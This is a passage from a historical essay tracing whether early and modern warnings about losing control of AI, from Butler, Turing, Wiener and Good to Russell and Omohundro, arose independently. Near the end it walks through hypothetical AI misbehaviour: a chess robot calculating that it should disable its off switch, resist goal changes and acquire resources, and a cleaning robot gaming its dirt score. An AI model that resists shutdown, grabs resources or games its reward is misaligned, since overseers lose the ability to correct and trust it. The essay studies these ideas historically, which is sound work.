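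Honest forgetting is not a defence in copyright law. In 1976 a judge ruled that George Harrison had taken the tune of "My Sweet Lord" from "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons. The judge concluded that Harrison had known the earlier song and had copied it subconsciously rather than deliberately, which is effectively a finding of cryptomnesia.

Some courts used to require less similarity where the evidence of access was strong. The federal appeals court for the western states abandoned that rule in 2020, in a case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven", partly because almost everyone now has access to almost everything online. Likewise, anyone who has written about AI since the early 2000s could have found the older warnings in a few minutes. Access alone therefore no longer distinguishes one author from another, and the judgment depends more on the unusual details their work shares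 with the earlier warnings.

Nobody could make a case, by a court's standards, that Levin copied. The evidence that he had access to the other work is weak, and the similarities are the kind that people working independently on the same mathematics would produce.

But historians should not adopt the legal rules wholesale. Copyright protects an author's expression, not ideas, so an essay that takes another's argument but puts it in different words does not infringe. The burden of proof is a more important difference. A plaintiff has to prove copying, and if the evidence is insufficient, the court treats the works as independent. That is fair when the defendant may have to pay damages. But someone who cites two thinkers' independence as a reason to believe them has to show that they were independent, and a lack of evidence of copying is not enough to show it.

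### A grade for each claim

Cook and Levin need more than one grade. Their step from many search problems to one that represents them all counts as separate, because the dates, the barriers, the differences between the papers and the testimony all support this. But the ideas they used to take it, such as Turing's machine and Rabin's questions, came from common sources.

The control concern divides in the same way, into four claims that a person may pick up at different times. Suppose a programmer reads Good on the intelligence explosion and becomes convinced that machines will surpass people. Some years later she sets a program to win a game, watches it gain points by exploiting a fault in the scoring, and concludes that goal mismatch is a real danger. When a colleague mentions that Wiener doubted whether people could stop a fast machine in time, she works out her own reasons to agree. She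 expects the result to be a catastrophe mainly because she grew up with *The Terminator*.

Her belief about machines surpassing humans is derived, the one about goal mismatch is separate, the one about failed correction is prompted, and the one about catastrophe comes from a source she shares with millions of people. She therefore didn't discover AI risk as a whole independently, but she was more than a follower of Good because she learned part of it from her own program.

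## Were the warnings of Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good independent?

The real authors' cases are as mixed as the imaginary programmer's. Turing acknowledged taking part of his warning from a novel by Butler, and Wiener credited Butler with the same part. Good probably owed a good deal to conversation, but he cited only himself when he wrote about an intelligence explosion. Three of the six possible pairs among the four authors include Butler. He died in 1902, when Wiener was seven and Turing and Good were not yet born, so any influence in those pairs ran from Butler to the others.

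### Butler and his readers

According to The Press' *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler's letter appeared in that newspaper on 13 June 1863. Few people outside New Zealand can have seen it at the time. The idea reached a wider public through his novel *Erewhon*. According to History of Information's *In his Novel "Erewhon" Samuel Butler Describes Artificial Consciousness*, Butler published the book anonymously in London in 1872 and expanded part of it from his New Zealand letters. The Erewhonians think machines are potentially dangerous and have destroyed most of them in a revolution.

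Turing knew Butler's *Erewhon*. He listed it among the references to his 1950 article "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", citing the three chapters about machines. In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he wrote that he expected machines to take control in the way mentioned in *Erewhon*. Muehlhauser's timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes this sentence but stops before the reference to Butler, so a reader who has only the timeline sees two people making the same prediction eighty-eight years apart, with no sign that Turing had read Butler.

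Turing may have added the reference to Butler as an afterthought, but he gives hardly any argument of his own for the takeover and cites Butler instead. This part of his warning is best graded as derived. He had his own reasons for believing that machines would surpass people. Butler reasoned from the speed at which machines had evolved, while Turing relied on his own work on what a digital computer can do and on the prospect that computers could learn. *Erewhon* may have suggested the possibility to him, but it could not have given him those reasons.

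Wiener also acknowledged Butler. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he complained that people had "flatly contradicted" Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. He explained that machines had only power in Butler's day but had gained some capacity for thought and communication by 1960.

Most of Wiener's argument has no counterpart in Butler. Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Without evolving or rebelling, it makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner may go bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener also cited tales of wishes and magic: the sorcerer's apprentice, the fisherman and the genie, and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". These are a more likely source for his concern about goal mismatch than anything in Butler.

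Turing and Wiener both expect machines to dominate people, but their agreement goes back to Samuel Butler, the Victorian satirist, whom both name. It should not count as two discoveries of that claim.

Good's case is harder to judge. He did not cite Butler in his 1965 article, but *Erewhon* was famous in the England where he grew up, and he could have heard about it from Turing. The missing reference is therefore weak evidence that he did not know the book.

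### Who could have heard Turing's talks

Turing's 1951 warnings could have influenced Wiener or Good only if the warnings reached them. The simpler case is the broadcast "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC's Third Programme, a network for intellectual and cultural talks, carried on 15 May 1951 and again on 3 July. Turing's mother, Sara, recalled in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter of her biography of him, that he refused to listen to the first transmission with her at his house but plucked up the courage to hear the repeat.

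Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, cites a 1949 BBC estimate that the Third Programme drew 1 percent of the corporation's radio audience. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* puts that audience at about 100,000 and says that a listener in Switzerland could have picked up the signal, although 30 percent of Britain could not hear it clearly or at all. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, nobody kept a recording of Turing's talk, and the script went into his papers. Scholars first printed it in 1999. For nearly half a century, hardly anyone could have learned of Turing's remark about switching off the power unless they had heard the talk on one of two evenings or been told about it by someone who had.

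The other talk contains the stronger prediction. The archive's catalogue entry for *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951) lists it as a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. An editorial introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)* explains that the '51 Society was a radio programme, produced by the BBC Home Service in its Manchester studio, in which a guest gave a talk each week and a panel then discussed it. The regular panellists included the philosopher Michael Polanyi and two mathematicians who had worked with Turing during the war, Max Newman and Peter Hilton. This second talk may therefore have had a radio audience too, and at least several of Turing's colleagues could have heard it.

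Turing's Manchester talk was probably in print by 1959, although people often say it stayed unpublished until the 1990s. Sara Turing's biography, *Alan M. Turing*, first came out that year, and its contents include a chapter on computing machinery that seems to have printed the text of the talk. If so, Turing's prediction that machines would take control was in print before Wiener's article and Good's most famous one, though a small British biography was an unlikely place to look for it.

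Wiener did not need either talk. His essay for the *New York Times* dates from 1949, two years before Turing spoke.

### Turing and Good

Good joined the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in 1941 and became Turing's main statistical assistant. Turing was already thinking about intelligent machines. Donald Michie, a codebreaker who later founded AI research at Edinburgh, recalled that he, Turing and Good used to meet to discuss a "child machine", one that people would teach rather than program with everything it needed to know. After the war Good taught at Manchester in Newman's department, and in September 1948 he and Turing exchanged letters about machines that could play chess.

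Turing and Good also belonged to the same dining club, the Ratio Club, which the neurologist John Bates founded in London in 1949 for younger scientists interested in cybernetics. Turing spoke there in December 1950 about educating a digital computer. Good may have missed that talk, but he almost certainly knew what Turing thought about machine learning.

None of this appears in the reference list of Good's 1965 article, which has more than a hundred entries, twenty-nine of them by Good and none by Turing. Someone who applied the citation test mechanically would conclude that Good owed Turing nothing, which the biography makes almost impossible to believe. The list does include six other members of the Ratio Club, among them W. Ross Ashby and W. Grey Walter, who both built machines that imitated aspects of living behaviour. Good also mentions that Newman told him privately in 1946 that a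 mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". He acknowledged this casual remark but not his years of talk with Turing, perhaps because nobody can point to the moment at which a long conversation gave them an idea.

One of Good's ideas about teaching machines probably came from those conversations. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, and wrote that its instruction would resemble that of a child. Turing made the same comparison in Manchester when he argued that a machine would need an education to become intelligent in a reasonable time. Somebody else who believed in learning machines might have thought of children unaided, so the similarity would prove nothing if the two men had been strangers, but by Michie's account they used to discuss exactly this.

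No record shows that Turing and Good talked about machines taking over. The recollections and letters are about learning and chess. Michie gave his account decades later, when Turing was famous, and people tend to remember their conversations with famous men as more important than they seemed at the time. Good's contact with Turing explains why he took the idea of a machine as clever as a person seriously long before most statisticians did, but it doesn't explain his warning.

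Good's main argument also seems to be his own. Nothing in Turing's talks corresponds to the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. Good cited three of his own earlier pieces for that idea, the first a 1951 review of a book by the mathematician Douglas Hartree. A commenter on Muehlhauser's timeline thought the review already hinted at the explosion. The review is on page 107 of the journal's 1951 volume, so it probably came out before Turing's broadcast in May.

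Good found it curious that people made the point so seldom outside science fiction. He probably would not have written that if he remembered Turing making it over dinner. He complained that even very intelligent people overlooked it, and gave B. V. Bowden as an example. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine with the intelligence of a man was pointless, because it is easier to construct brains by the usual method. He had worked in Manchester for the company that built the university's computer and had edited a book to which Turing contributed, so knowing Turing was evidently not enough to give someone the idea.

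Another possible link is that Turing and Good both discussed switching off a machine's power, but this overlap is poor evidence of influence because an off switch is an obvious safeguard against a machine that may be dangerous. Turing mentioned the idea in his broadcast. When Good replied in 1970 to people who wanted to be ready to switch off the power, he attributed the suggestion only to "some people".

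For Turing and Good, the idea that machines could surpass humans is therefore best graded as prompted. Good came to expect thinking machines during his time with Turing, or at least became more confident in that expectation, and then drew a new conclusion from it. We don't know whether he also got from Turing the idea that machines might supplant humanity.

### Turing and Wiener

Wiener (1948) recalled in *Cybernetics* that he visited England in the spring of 1947 and discussed the fundamental ideas of cybernetics with Turing at Teddington, where Turing was designing a computer for the National Physical Laboratory. This conversation took place before either man had published a warning.

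The meeting shows that Turing and Wiener had contact, but neither needed the other to take machine learning seriously. Both had the mathematics of computation to start from. In February 1947, before Wiener arrived, Turing had told the London Mathematical Society that he wanted a machine that could learn from experience. He set out his ideas at length in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a laboratory report that was first published in 1968, four years after Wiener's death.

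Turing and Wiener also both rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what people put into it. Wiener opened his 1960 article by attacking this view. Turing had replied to it ten years earlier, calling it Lady Lovelace's objection after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could originate nothing. Almost everyone who spoke in public about computers met this objection, so the shared answer doesn't suggest that one man borrowed from the other.

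The strongest sign that Turing and Wiener reasoned independently is what each left out. Neither of Turing's talks mentions goal mismatch, which was central to Wiener's case. If Wiener had persuaded Turing of the danger at Teddington, one would expect some trace of that argument in the talks. Turing wrote instead about machines that surpass people and then rule them, an idea he could have found in Butler. Wiener's general alarm, which British newspapers reported after 1948, may still have prompted Turing to raise the subject.

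### Wiener and Good

Wiener and Good are the most important pair, because they share more of the control concern than any other two, but they are also the pair with the least evidence. Neither man cited the other in the works that contain their warnings, and no meeting between them is known.

Good almost certainly wrote his remark about giving machines the right aim before Wiener wrote his article, but he could still have got the idea from Wiener. The remark appears in Good's 1959 report for IBM, and Wiener adapted his article from a lecture he gave in Chicago on 27 December of that year. But Wiener had already made his case in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a popular book that retells the stories of the genie and the monkey's paw and compares a learning machine to the genie. Good belonged to a cybernetics dining club when Wiener was the most famous cyberneticist alive, so he could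 easily have read the book or heard others discuss it.

Wiener and Good had one source in common by 1965. Wiener's chief example of a machine that escapes its maker's control was Arthur Samuel's draughts program at IBM, which could beat Samuel after ten to twenty hours of play and practice. Good's reference list includes two of Samuel's papers on machine learning and games. The program could have supplied both men with the premise that a machine can outdo its author at a task, but they could not have taken the warning from it because it didn't contain one.

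Good's and Wiener's texts share very little detail. Good doesn't mention genies, a bottle factory or a machine that ruins its owner by obeying him. His 1970 comparison of machines to politicians doesn't sound like Wiener either. People distrust politicians because they may pursue their own interests, and hardly anyone fears that a politician will follow instructions too literally. If Good had recently absorbed Wiener's argument, the literal-minded servant is the part he would most likely have kept, since it is vivid and Wiener used it whenever he explained the problem.

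That counts in favour of separate reasoning, but only modestly. Good gave the matter one sentence in 1959, which leaves little to compare. He could have picked up from Wiener the bare conclusion that machines need the right purpose and forgotten where he had met it. By 1970 he had also had ten years to read Wiener's article in *Science*, one of the most widely read scientific journals. Wiener argued that correction could fail because machines act too fast, and Good argued that it could fail because they are too cunning. This difference shows that Good did his own thinking about failed correction, but not that he would have raised the problem if Wiener had never written. A letter, or a copy of one of Wiener's books with Good's dated notes, could settle this. Until one turns up, "prompted at most" is the fair grade for both claims.

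### Writers across the Iron Curtain

The Soviet bloc seems the most likely place to find a further independent case, since barriers to travel and post there are much of the evidence that Levin worked without Cook. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem is the obvious candidate. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book of speculation about the future of technology, he discussed machines that would amplify intelligence far beyond the human level, and the dangers of "electrocracy", his term for government by machine. Because nobody would be able to follow such a machine's reasoning, people would find it hard to tell whether a painful measure was a mistake or a necessary part of the plan. This is close to Wiener's fear that understanding may come too late.

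Lem had read Wiener, however. In the late 1940s he worked for a science seminar in Kraków that received books from the West, and he later said that he had taught himself English by working through *Cybernetics* with a dictionary. In 1957 he published a book of dialogues on cybernetics. His version of the concern should therefore be graded as prompted, even though it is more inventive than most.

Soviet writers had a worse start, because the official press condemned cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience in the early 1950s. But the condemnation also spread Wiener's name, and the military engineer Anatoly Kitov read *Cybernetics* in a restricted library. In 1955 Kitov and two well-known mathematicians defended the subject in the country's leading philosophy journal, and a Russian translation of the book followed in 1958. Most of the enthusiasts wanted to use computers to help plan the economy.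 They had only just made their field politically acceptable, so they had little reason to tell officials that it might end in disaster.

The nearest Soviet match is a short story, "Crabs on the Island" (1958), by the physicist Anatoly Dneprov. An inventor lands on an island with a small metal crab that builds copies of itself out of any metal it finds. He wants the crabs to compete for scarce metal until evolution produces a superb weapon of sabotage. They compete as planned, but he cannot stop them, and a giant crab finally kills him to get at the metal in his teeth. The story works out both goal mismatch and failed correction more concretely than Good does. But Dneprov published it in the same year as the Russian *Cybernetics* and three years after the Soviet debate had opened, so we cannot treat him as cut off from Wiener. The idea of self-reproducing machines may also owe something to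 von Neumann. The Iron Curtain was a much weaker barrier to a famous book with a simple message than to the technical paper on logic that it kept out for two years.

### Arthur Samuel's objection

Samuel is an especially valuable example of an informed person who rejected the concern, because he had worked on learning machines himself. He answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article.

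Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints Samuel's argument for his remark that a machine is not a genie. He wrote that any intentions a machine appears to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. Anyone who disagrees, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

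Samuel's argument correctly describes his own program. It won at draughts because Samuel wanted it to win, and it adjusted its strategy by a method he had chosen. But the argument doesn't address Wiener's fear of literal obedience, and the "subsidiary intentions" make the problem worse. If a machine works out its own intermediate aims, the programmer may not know what they will be, even after supplying the rules that produce them. Samuel, for example, did not know which moves his program would choose, or it could not have beaten him.

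Samuel's closing dilemma would not have troubled Turing either, because Turing was willing to accept the option that Samuel thought absurd. According to Jones, Turing argued in his broadcast that if the brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer could be a sort of brain.

Samuel (1981) also objected, reasonably, to people who blame the computer "for man's failings". If a general lets a machine fight a war by the rules of a game, the general is at fault. Samuel made this objection in comments on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s, which he sent to a colleague more than twenty years later.

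By then Samuel was calling Wiener's later attitude an almost paranoid obsession, and he thought events had shown the fears to be largely unjustified. That verdict was premature, because Wiener was worried about machines that act quickly, irrevocably and beyond their operators' understanding, and by 1981 people had let few machines do this in anything important. Samuel himself said that Wiener would have worried far more if he had foreseen how fast computers would improve.

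Samuel's comments also quote Wiener's earlier paper, which located the danger of machines in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and denied that machines had any independent will. Wiener seems to have always held this view, though Samuel thought it was a calmer one that Wiener later abandoned. The two men's views were closer than their quarrel suggests.

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives IBM as his employer and calls AI neither a myth nor a threat to man. He held the same view in 1981, long after he had left IBM for Stanford, so his salary from a company that sold computers can't be the whole explanation for it.

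Hartree, Newman and two computer engineers, Freddie Williams and Maurice Wilkes, spoke in the same 1951 radio series as Turing, and Jones found repeated assurances in the talks that listeners should not credit computers with intelligence of their own. Hartree meant to reassure people when he said that a machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly", but Wiener saw danger in that same obedience. The two men agreed on how computers behave but not on whether it was worrying, so familiarity with the machines did not by itself lead a person to the concern. Muehlhauser's timeline doesn't count the experts who never raised the concern, such as the other four speakers in this series. Turing is the only one of the five known to have raised the possibility that machines might supersede humanity.

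### Grades for the six pairs

The first table sets out the evidence. It omits funding because nothing suggests that money led any of the four to the concern. IBM paid for Good's 1959 report, but a computer company had no obvious reason to want a warning about human extermination.

| Pair | Dates and access | Citations | Contact and testimony | Shared sources or details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Turing | *Erewhon* in print from 1872 | Turing lists it in 1950 and names it in 1951 | No contact possible | Machines take control |
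| Butler and Wiener | *Erewhon* in print from 1872 | Wiener credits Butler in 1960 | No contact possible | Machines dominate people |
| Butler and Good | *Erewhon* in print from 1872 | None in Good's 1965 article | Turing a possible go-between | None found |
| Turing and Wiener | Wiener's 1949 essay comes before Turing's talks | Neither credits the other with the warning | Met in 1947, by Wiener's account | Both name Butler |
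| Turing and Good | Good's first hint and Turing's talks all date from 1951 | None in Good's 1965 article | Colleagues from 1941; Michie recalls their discussions | A machine taught like a child |
| Wiener and Good | Good's 1959 report comes before Wiener's lecture but after his 1950 book | Neither cites the other | No meeting found | Samuel's draughts program |

In the second table, a dash means that at least one of the two authors did not make the claim. "At most" marks the greatest dependence for which there is real evidence, though the two may have reached the claim independently.

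| Pair | Surpassing | Goal mismatch | Failed correction | Catastrophe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Turing | Prompted at most | – | – | Derived | High for catastrophe, medium for surpassing |
| Butler and Wiener | Prompted at most | – | Separate | Derived as to dominance, separate as to ruin in war | Medium |
| Butler and Good | Separate | – | Separate | Separate | Low: little evidence either way |
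| Turing and Wiener | Common-source: theory of computation | – | – | Common-source: Butler | Medium |
| Turing and Good | Prompted | – | – | Prompted at most | Medium for surpassing, low for catastrophe |
| Wiener and Good | Separate | Prompted at most | Prompted at most | Separate | Low |

The four warnings have three origins: Butler, Wiener, and the circle around Turing, which included Good. Each origin contributed a different idea. Butler warned that machines could take over, Wiener warned that a machine could ruin people by obeying them, and Turing and Good gave reasons to expect computers to overtake their makers. Only Wiener and Good made all four claims that together form the control concern. We cannot establish from the record that Good would have reached it without Wiener, so we can be confident of only one origin for the whole concern.

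## Did researchers after 1990 reach the concern outside transhumanist networks?

In 1970 Good asked for an association to discuss what ultraintelligent machines might do. Something like it existed from the 1990s, which makes later cases harder to judge than his. Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good could influence one another only through books, talks and acquaintances. A researcher who became worried after 1990 could also have met people whose main interest was the control concern and who had worked out the argument in detail.

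### How the idea could travel

The Extropians mailing list started in 1991. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute followed in 2000, and from 2006 it ran the Singularity Summits, public meetings where well-known computer scientists spoke alongside transhumanists. *Timeline of AI safety* names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key early funders. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, made AI risk a priority in 2016 and soon gave much larger sums, including $30 million to the AI company OpenAI in 2017. By then the field was separating from transhumanism, so a newcomer could learn the idea from a grant-funded colleague without ever meeting an Extropian.

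The mailing list is the hardest of these channels to check, because its subscribers agreed to keep the early discussions private. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser wrote that the agreement covered everything before 1998. A reader then found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 public messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. But the years from 1991 to 1995 are missing, and the two earliest cases below date from 1994 and 1995. Even a complete archive would not show who read the list without posting.

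The public messages do show how much was available there. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, expresses constant surprise at how much of today's discussion of AI and existential risk already appears in them. In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity on the list with Vinge, who had popularized the term, and Yudkowsky joined in.

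Membership is still a poor guide to where someone's ideas came from. Marvin Minsky was a notable member of the list, and he is also one of the four prominent figures whom Dafoe and Russell cited to show that the concern belongs to mainstream science. Muehlhauser's timeline credits Minsky with discussing in 1984, seven years before the list began, how machines' goals might go wrong, but that discussion was an afterword to a story by Vinge. Minsky's case therefore partly supports both accounts of where the concern came from.

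### A first law for software

The earliest case is *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), in which two computer scientists at the University of Washington asked how to stop machines from doing harm while they obey orders. (This is the same Oren Etzioni whose survey Dafoe and Russell attacked in 2016.) They were interested in "softbots", programs that run errands on a computer as a robot might in a building. In one example, a softbot told to bring disk use below 90 percent does so by deleting irreplaceable files. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves the steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

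Their solution was to give the agent standing instructions about what it must leave alone. The stronger kind, called *dont-disturb*, names a condition C that the agent must never make false. Suppose a plan consists of n actions, which take the world from its initial state W₀ through W₁, W₂ and so on to Wₙ. The plan respects dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j from 1 to n,

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

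For the softbot, C might be "this file still exists or has a copy on tape", and the rule applies to each file separately. The agent doesn't have to repair damage that was there when it started. This makes the rules easier to combine, since an agent that changes nothing will satisfy any set of them.

Before the agent adds an action to its plan, it checks whether the action could break a rule. If the damage was already there, the agent can go ahead. If the action does damage only under certain conditions, the agent can prevent those conditions. It can sometimes also add a step that prevents the violation, such as copying a file to tape before deleting it. Otherwise, it drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal. If every way is harmful, it refuses the order. A weaker instruction, *restore*, requires the agent to put things back when it has finished, for instance by compressing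 a file again after reading it. A direct order overrides *restore* but not *dont-disturb*.

Weld and Etzioni describe goal mismatch about as clearly as anyone has. Their agents follow an order exactly and leave the person who gave it worse off. But they make none of the other three claims. They say that the "positronic brain" of Isaac Asimov's robot stories is not yet within reach, and they discuss harm only to files and roads. They also don't fear that people will be unable to correct the machine, and in fact want an agent that will sometimes disobey the person in charge of it.

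Nothing in the record suggests that Weld and Etzioni took any of this from the transhumanists. Their reference list contains no Turing, Wiener, Good or Vinge, and most of it is technical work on how programs make plans. A university fund, the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation paid for the research. Their main source, named in the title, is Asimov's First Law, which comes from a 1942 story and forbids a robot to injure a human being. They also credit Asimov with the insight that a machine should not obey slavishly. They could have seen the rest for themselves, because anyone who builds a program that is allowed to delete files will soon think about which files it might delete. Their version of goal mismatch is best graded as common-source, since transhumanists had read Asimov too.

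When Etzioni played down the threat from superintelligent AI in 2016, Dafoe and Russell replied that even he had acknowledged the challenges. His position is consistent, because a person can believe that machines follow orders too literally and also believe that they will remain too limited for this to endanger humanity.

### Stuart Russell's textbook

Russell's case is unusually easy to date because he kept revising the same book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig. The first edition is dated 1995, and its last chapter has a short section called "What If We Do Succeed?" The section opens with a scene from David Lodge's novel *Small World* in which someone asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if they were right, and none of them seems to have thought about it. Russell and Norvig remarked that AI researchers could be just as confused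 by the question of what would happen if they succeeded.

In slides for a later talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell reproduced this passage beside another that probably comes from the same section. The second passage mentions a suggestion by the "futurists" Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec that humanity's own preservation may seem less important once it has created beings of higher intelligence. It ends, "Something to think about, anyway." Fredkin was a computer scientist who had discussed the difficulty of aligning superhuman machines' goals with people's in a 1979 book. Moravec was a roboticist whose *Mind Children* (1988) was admired by transhumanists. Russell therefore had help with the idea from the start, but he could have found all of it in print before the Extropians list existed.

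Russell's own recollection supports a modest reading of the 1995 section. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) said it was already obvious in 1994 that people would face a problem of control if they built systems smarter than themselves. To see this, he said, you only had to imagine being a gorilla and ask whether your ancestors should have produced humans. But he admitted that he had not then understood *why* people would fail to keep control. The gorilla comparison doesn't explain this, as he pointed out, because gorillas did not design humans. He also said that he had read a lot of science fiction as a boy, had seen *2001* and many episodes of *Star Trek*, and had been a straightforward optimist about technology. His testimony is credible because someone who wanted credit for an early discovery would be unlikely to volunteer that he had lacked the main argument.

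The second edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in 2003, lists six risks of developing AI in its chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, beginning with lost jobs and ending with "the end of the human race". This was five years before the two papers on AI risk that they later cited. They were fairly reassuring about the last risk, however, because they thought that robots designed to adopt their owners' goals would probably serve people and not conquer them.

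Yet an early chapter of the same edition contains an example of how an adopted goal can go wrong. If designers score a cleaning robot by the amount of dirt it picks up, it can score highest by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and picking it up again. Russell and Norvig concluded that designers should instead measure the result they want, which is a clean floor. They did not connect this example with their mention of the end of the human race some nine hundred pages later.

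Russell and Norvig had made the connection by the third edition of their textbook, in 2009. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a LessWrong forum post, reports that the edition had three and a half pages on the risk to humanity. Russell and Norvig gave the example of a machine whose goal is to minimise human suffering. Because people find ways to suffer even in paradise, the machine's best plan would be to kill everyone as soon as possible. They also warned that a machine that learns might develop in unintended ways. They quoted Good on the intelligence explosion and cited 2008 papers by Yudkowsky and by Steve Omohundro.

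Those citations are strong evidence that the networks influenced Russell's argument between 2003 and 2009. Russell also had personal contact with the networks, at least through his co-author Norvig, who spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2007, as did Omohundro.

Russell and Norvig summarised Yudkowsky as saying that designing a friendly AI is a problem of "mechanism design", the branch of economics concerned with rules that get good results from self-interested parties, and that it needs "checks and balances". A commenter on the LessWrong post, who had looked up Yudkowsky's paper, was fairly sure that it makes no such claim. He thought that Russell and Norvig had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or disagreed with him without drawing attention to it. In either case they had fitted the idea into their own way of thinking, so the full argument about goal mismatch is better graded as prompted than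 as derived.

About 1,200 universities used the book, according to the LessWrong post, so students around the world could encounter Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's arguments in an ordinary AI course. A computer scientist's lack of contact with transhumanists is therefore much weaker evidence of independence after 2009 than before.

#### Later contacts and money

Russell's public warnings became more urgent over the next few years. In *The Future of AI*, Russell (2013) introduced a panel at a major AI conference by saying that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. An academic journal paid for the panel, and the speakers included Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2014 Russell worked with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek on a newspaper article about superintelligent machines. That year he also became an adviser to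 a Cambridge existential-risk centre that Tallinn had co-founded.

Philanthropic money cannot explain why Russell came to hold his view, because it came later. In 2015 he received one of the grants that the Future of Life Institute distributed from a gift by Elon Musk. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he leads at Berkeley. He had asked his question in print about twenty years before either grant, and had published the argument about goals six years before the first. The money surely helped him to work on the problem full-time and to train students who share his view.

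Russell's slides for a later talk show where his mature argument came from. They must date from 2014 or later, because they quote an article from that year. His examples of dangerous goals include "make paper clips", which is Bostrom's, and he compares them to the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie, which were Wiener's favourites. His list of sub-goals that help with almost any aim, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, follows Omohundro.

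Russell's proposed remedy is more clearly his own, and he had part of it years before he could state the problem properly. He wanted machines to learn what people value by watching how they behave, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. He had proposed the method in 1998 as a way to work out what animals and people are trying to achieve, without mentioning runaway machines.

#### Two other authors

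Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, is a simpler case of prompting. He wrote in *Wired* in April 2000 that a conversation with Kurzweil and an early copy of Kurzweil's next book had alarmed him.

The legal scholar Richard Posner is a possible outsider. He discussed the danger in *Catastrophe* (2004), and a 2013 post by Yudkowsky's institute, quoted in *Timeline of AI safety*, says he appears to have been intellectually independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The post points out that Posner worried about machines that become self-aware and refuse to take orders from a "dumber species". This differs from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's concern, which suggests that Posner had not been reading Yudkowsky. But many films have the same plot, and he may have got the idea from *The Matrix*, Joy or Kurzweil.

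### Omohundro's chess robot

Russell said that in 1994 he had lacked an explanation of why a machine might resist control when nobody had built it to be hostile. Omohundro (2008) supplied one in "The Basic AI Drives", which argued that even a robot built to play chess would be dangerous without very careful design.

A small calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose the robot's only aim is to win games of chess, and it expects to win ten more before its owner switches it off tonight. If it disabled the switch, it would expect to win a thousand. Suppose also that an attempt to disable it has only a 5 percent chance of success and costs nothing if it fails. The robot then compares

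- leaving the switch alone: 10 wins
- trying to disable it: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5 wins

and tries to disable it. It needs no fear of death for this, only an aim that it can't pursue while it is off. The same reasoning favours getting hold of more computers, which would improve its play. It also tells against letting anyone change its goal to draughts, because the robot judges the change by how many games of chess it would win afterwards. Burden and colleagues list five of these "drives": self-preservation, self-improvement, rational behaviour, resistance to a change of goal, and the acquisition of resources. Bostrom later developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence".

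The argument assumes that the machine plans far ahead and chooses whatever best achieves its goals. Burden and colleagues point out that people don't obviously behave like this, so a machine as intelligent as a person might not either. The calculation also assumes that the robot takes the switch into account, which no chess program did in 2008. Omohundro's conclusion is therefore about a kind of machine that may or may not be built.

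Omohundro had plenty of contact with transhumanist networks. He presented his ideas at the 2007 Singularity Summit and published the paper in the 2008 proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Yudkowsky, Eric Drexler and Carl Shulman, among others, for discussing the ideas with him. Drexler was a prominent Extropian, and Shulman had played the guard in one of Yudkowsky's experiments on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement.

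Several people had already reached parts of the conclusion. Good's 1970 article and Bostrom's paperclip story both describe machines that keep people from stopping them. Muehlhauser finds self-preservation and the acquisition of resources in *The Adolescence of P-1*, a 1977 novel about an intelligent program that spreads through computer networks and fakes its own death.

Omohundro's own contribution was to derive these behaviours from the economic theory of rational choice, so the argument for them no longer depended on a single plot or example. In Whitty's terms, he found a new proof of a theorem that others had already stated. We can't tell from an acknowledgement whether Yudkowsky gave him the idea or commented on a finished draft, and Omohundro's long experience in machine learning would have let him work much of it out alone. Dated notes from before his first contact with the Singularity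 Institute could show that he did. Without them, "prompted" is the safest grade for all four claims.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the most influential cases because they helped invent the methods behind current AI. Both began warning the public about loss of control in spring 2023. Both said the main reason was that language models had become capable much sooner than they had expected.

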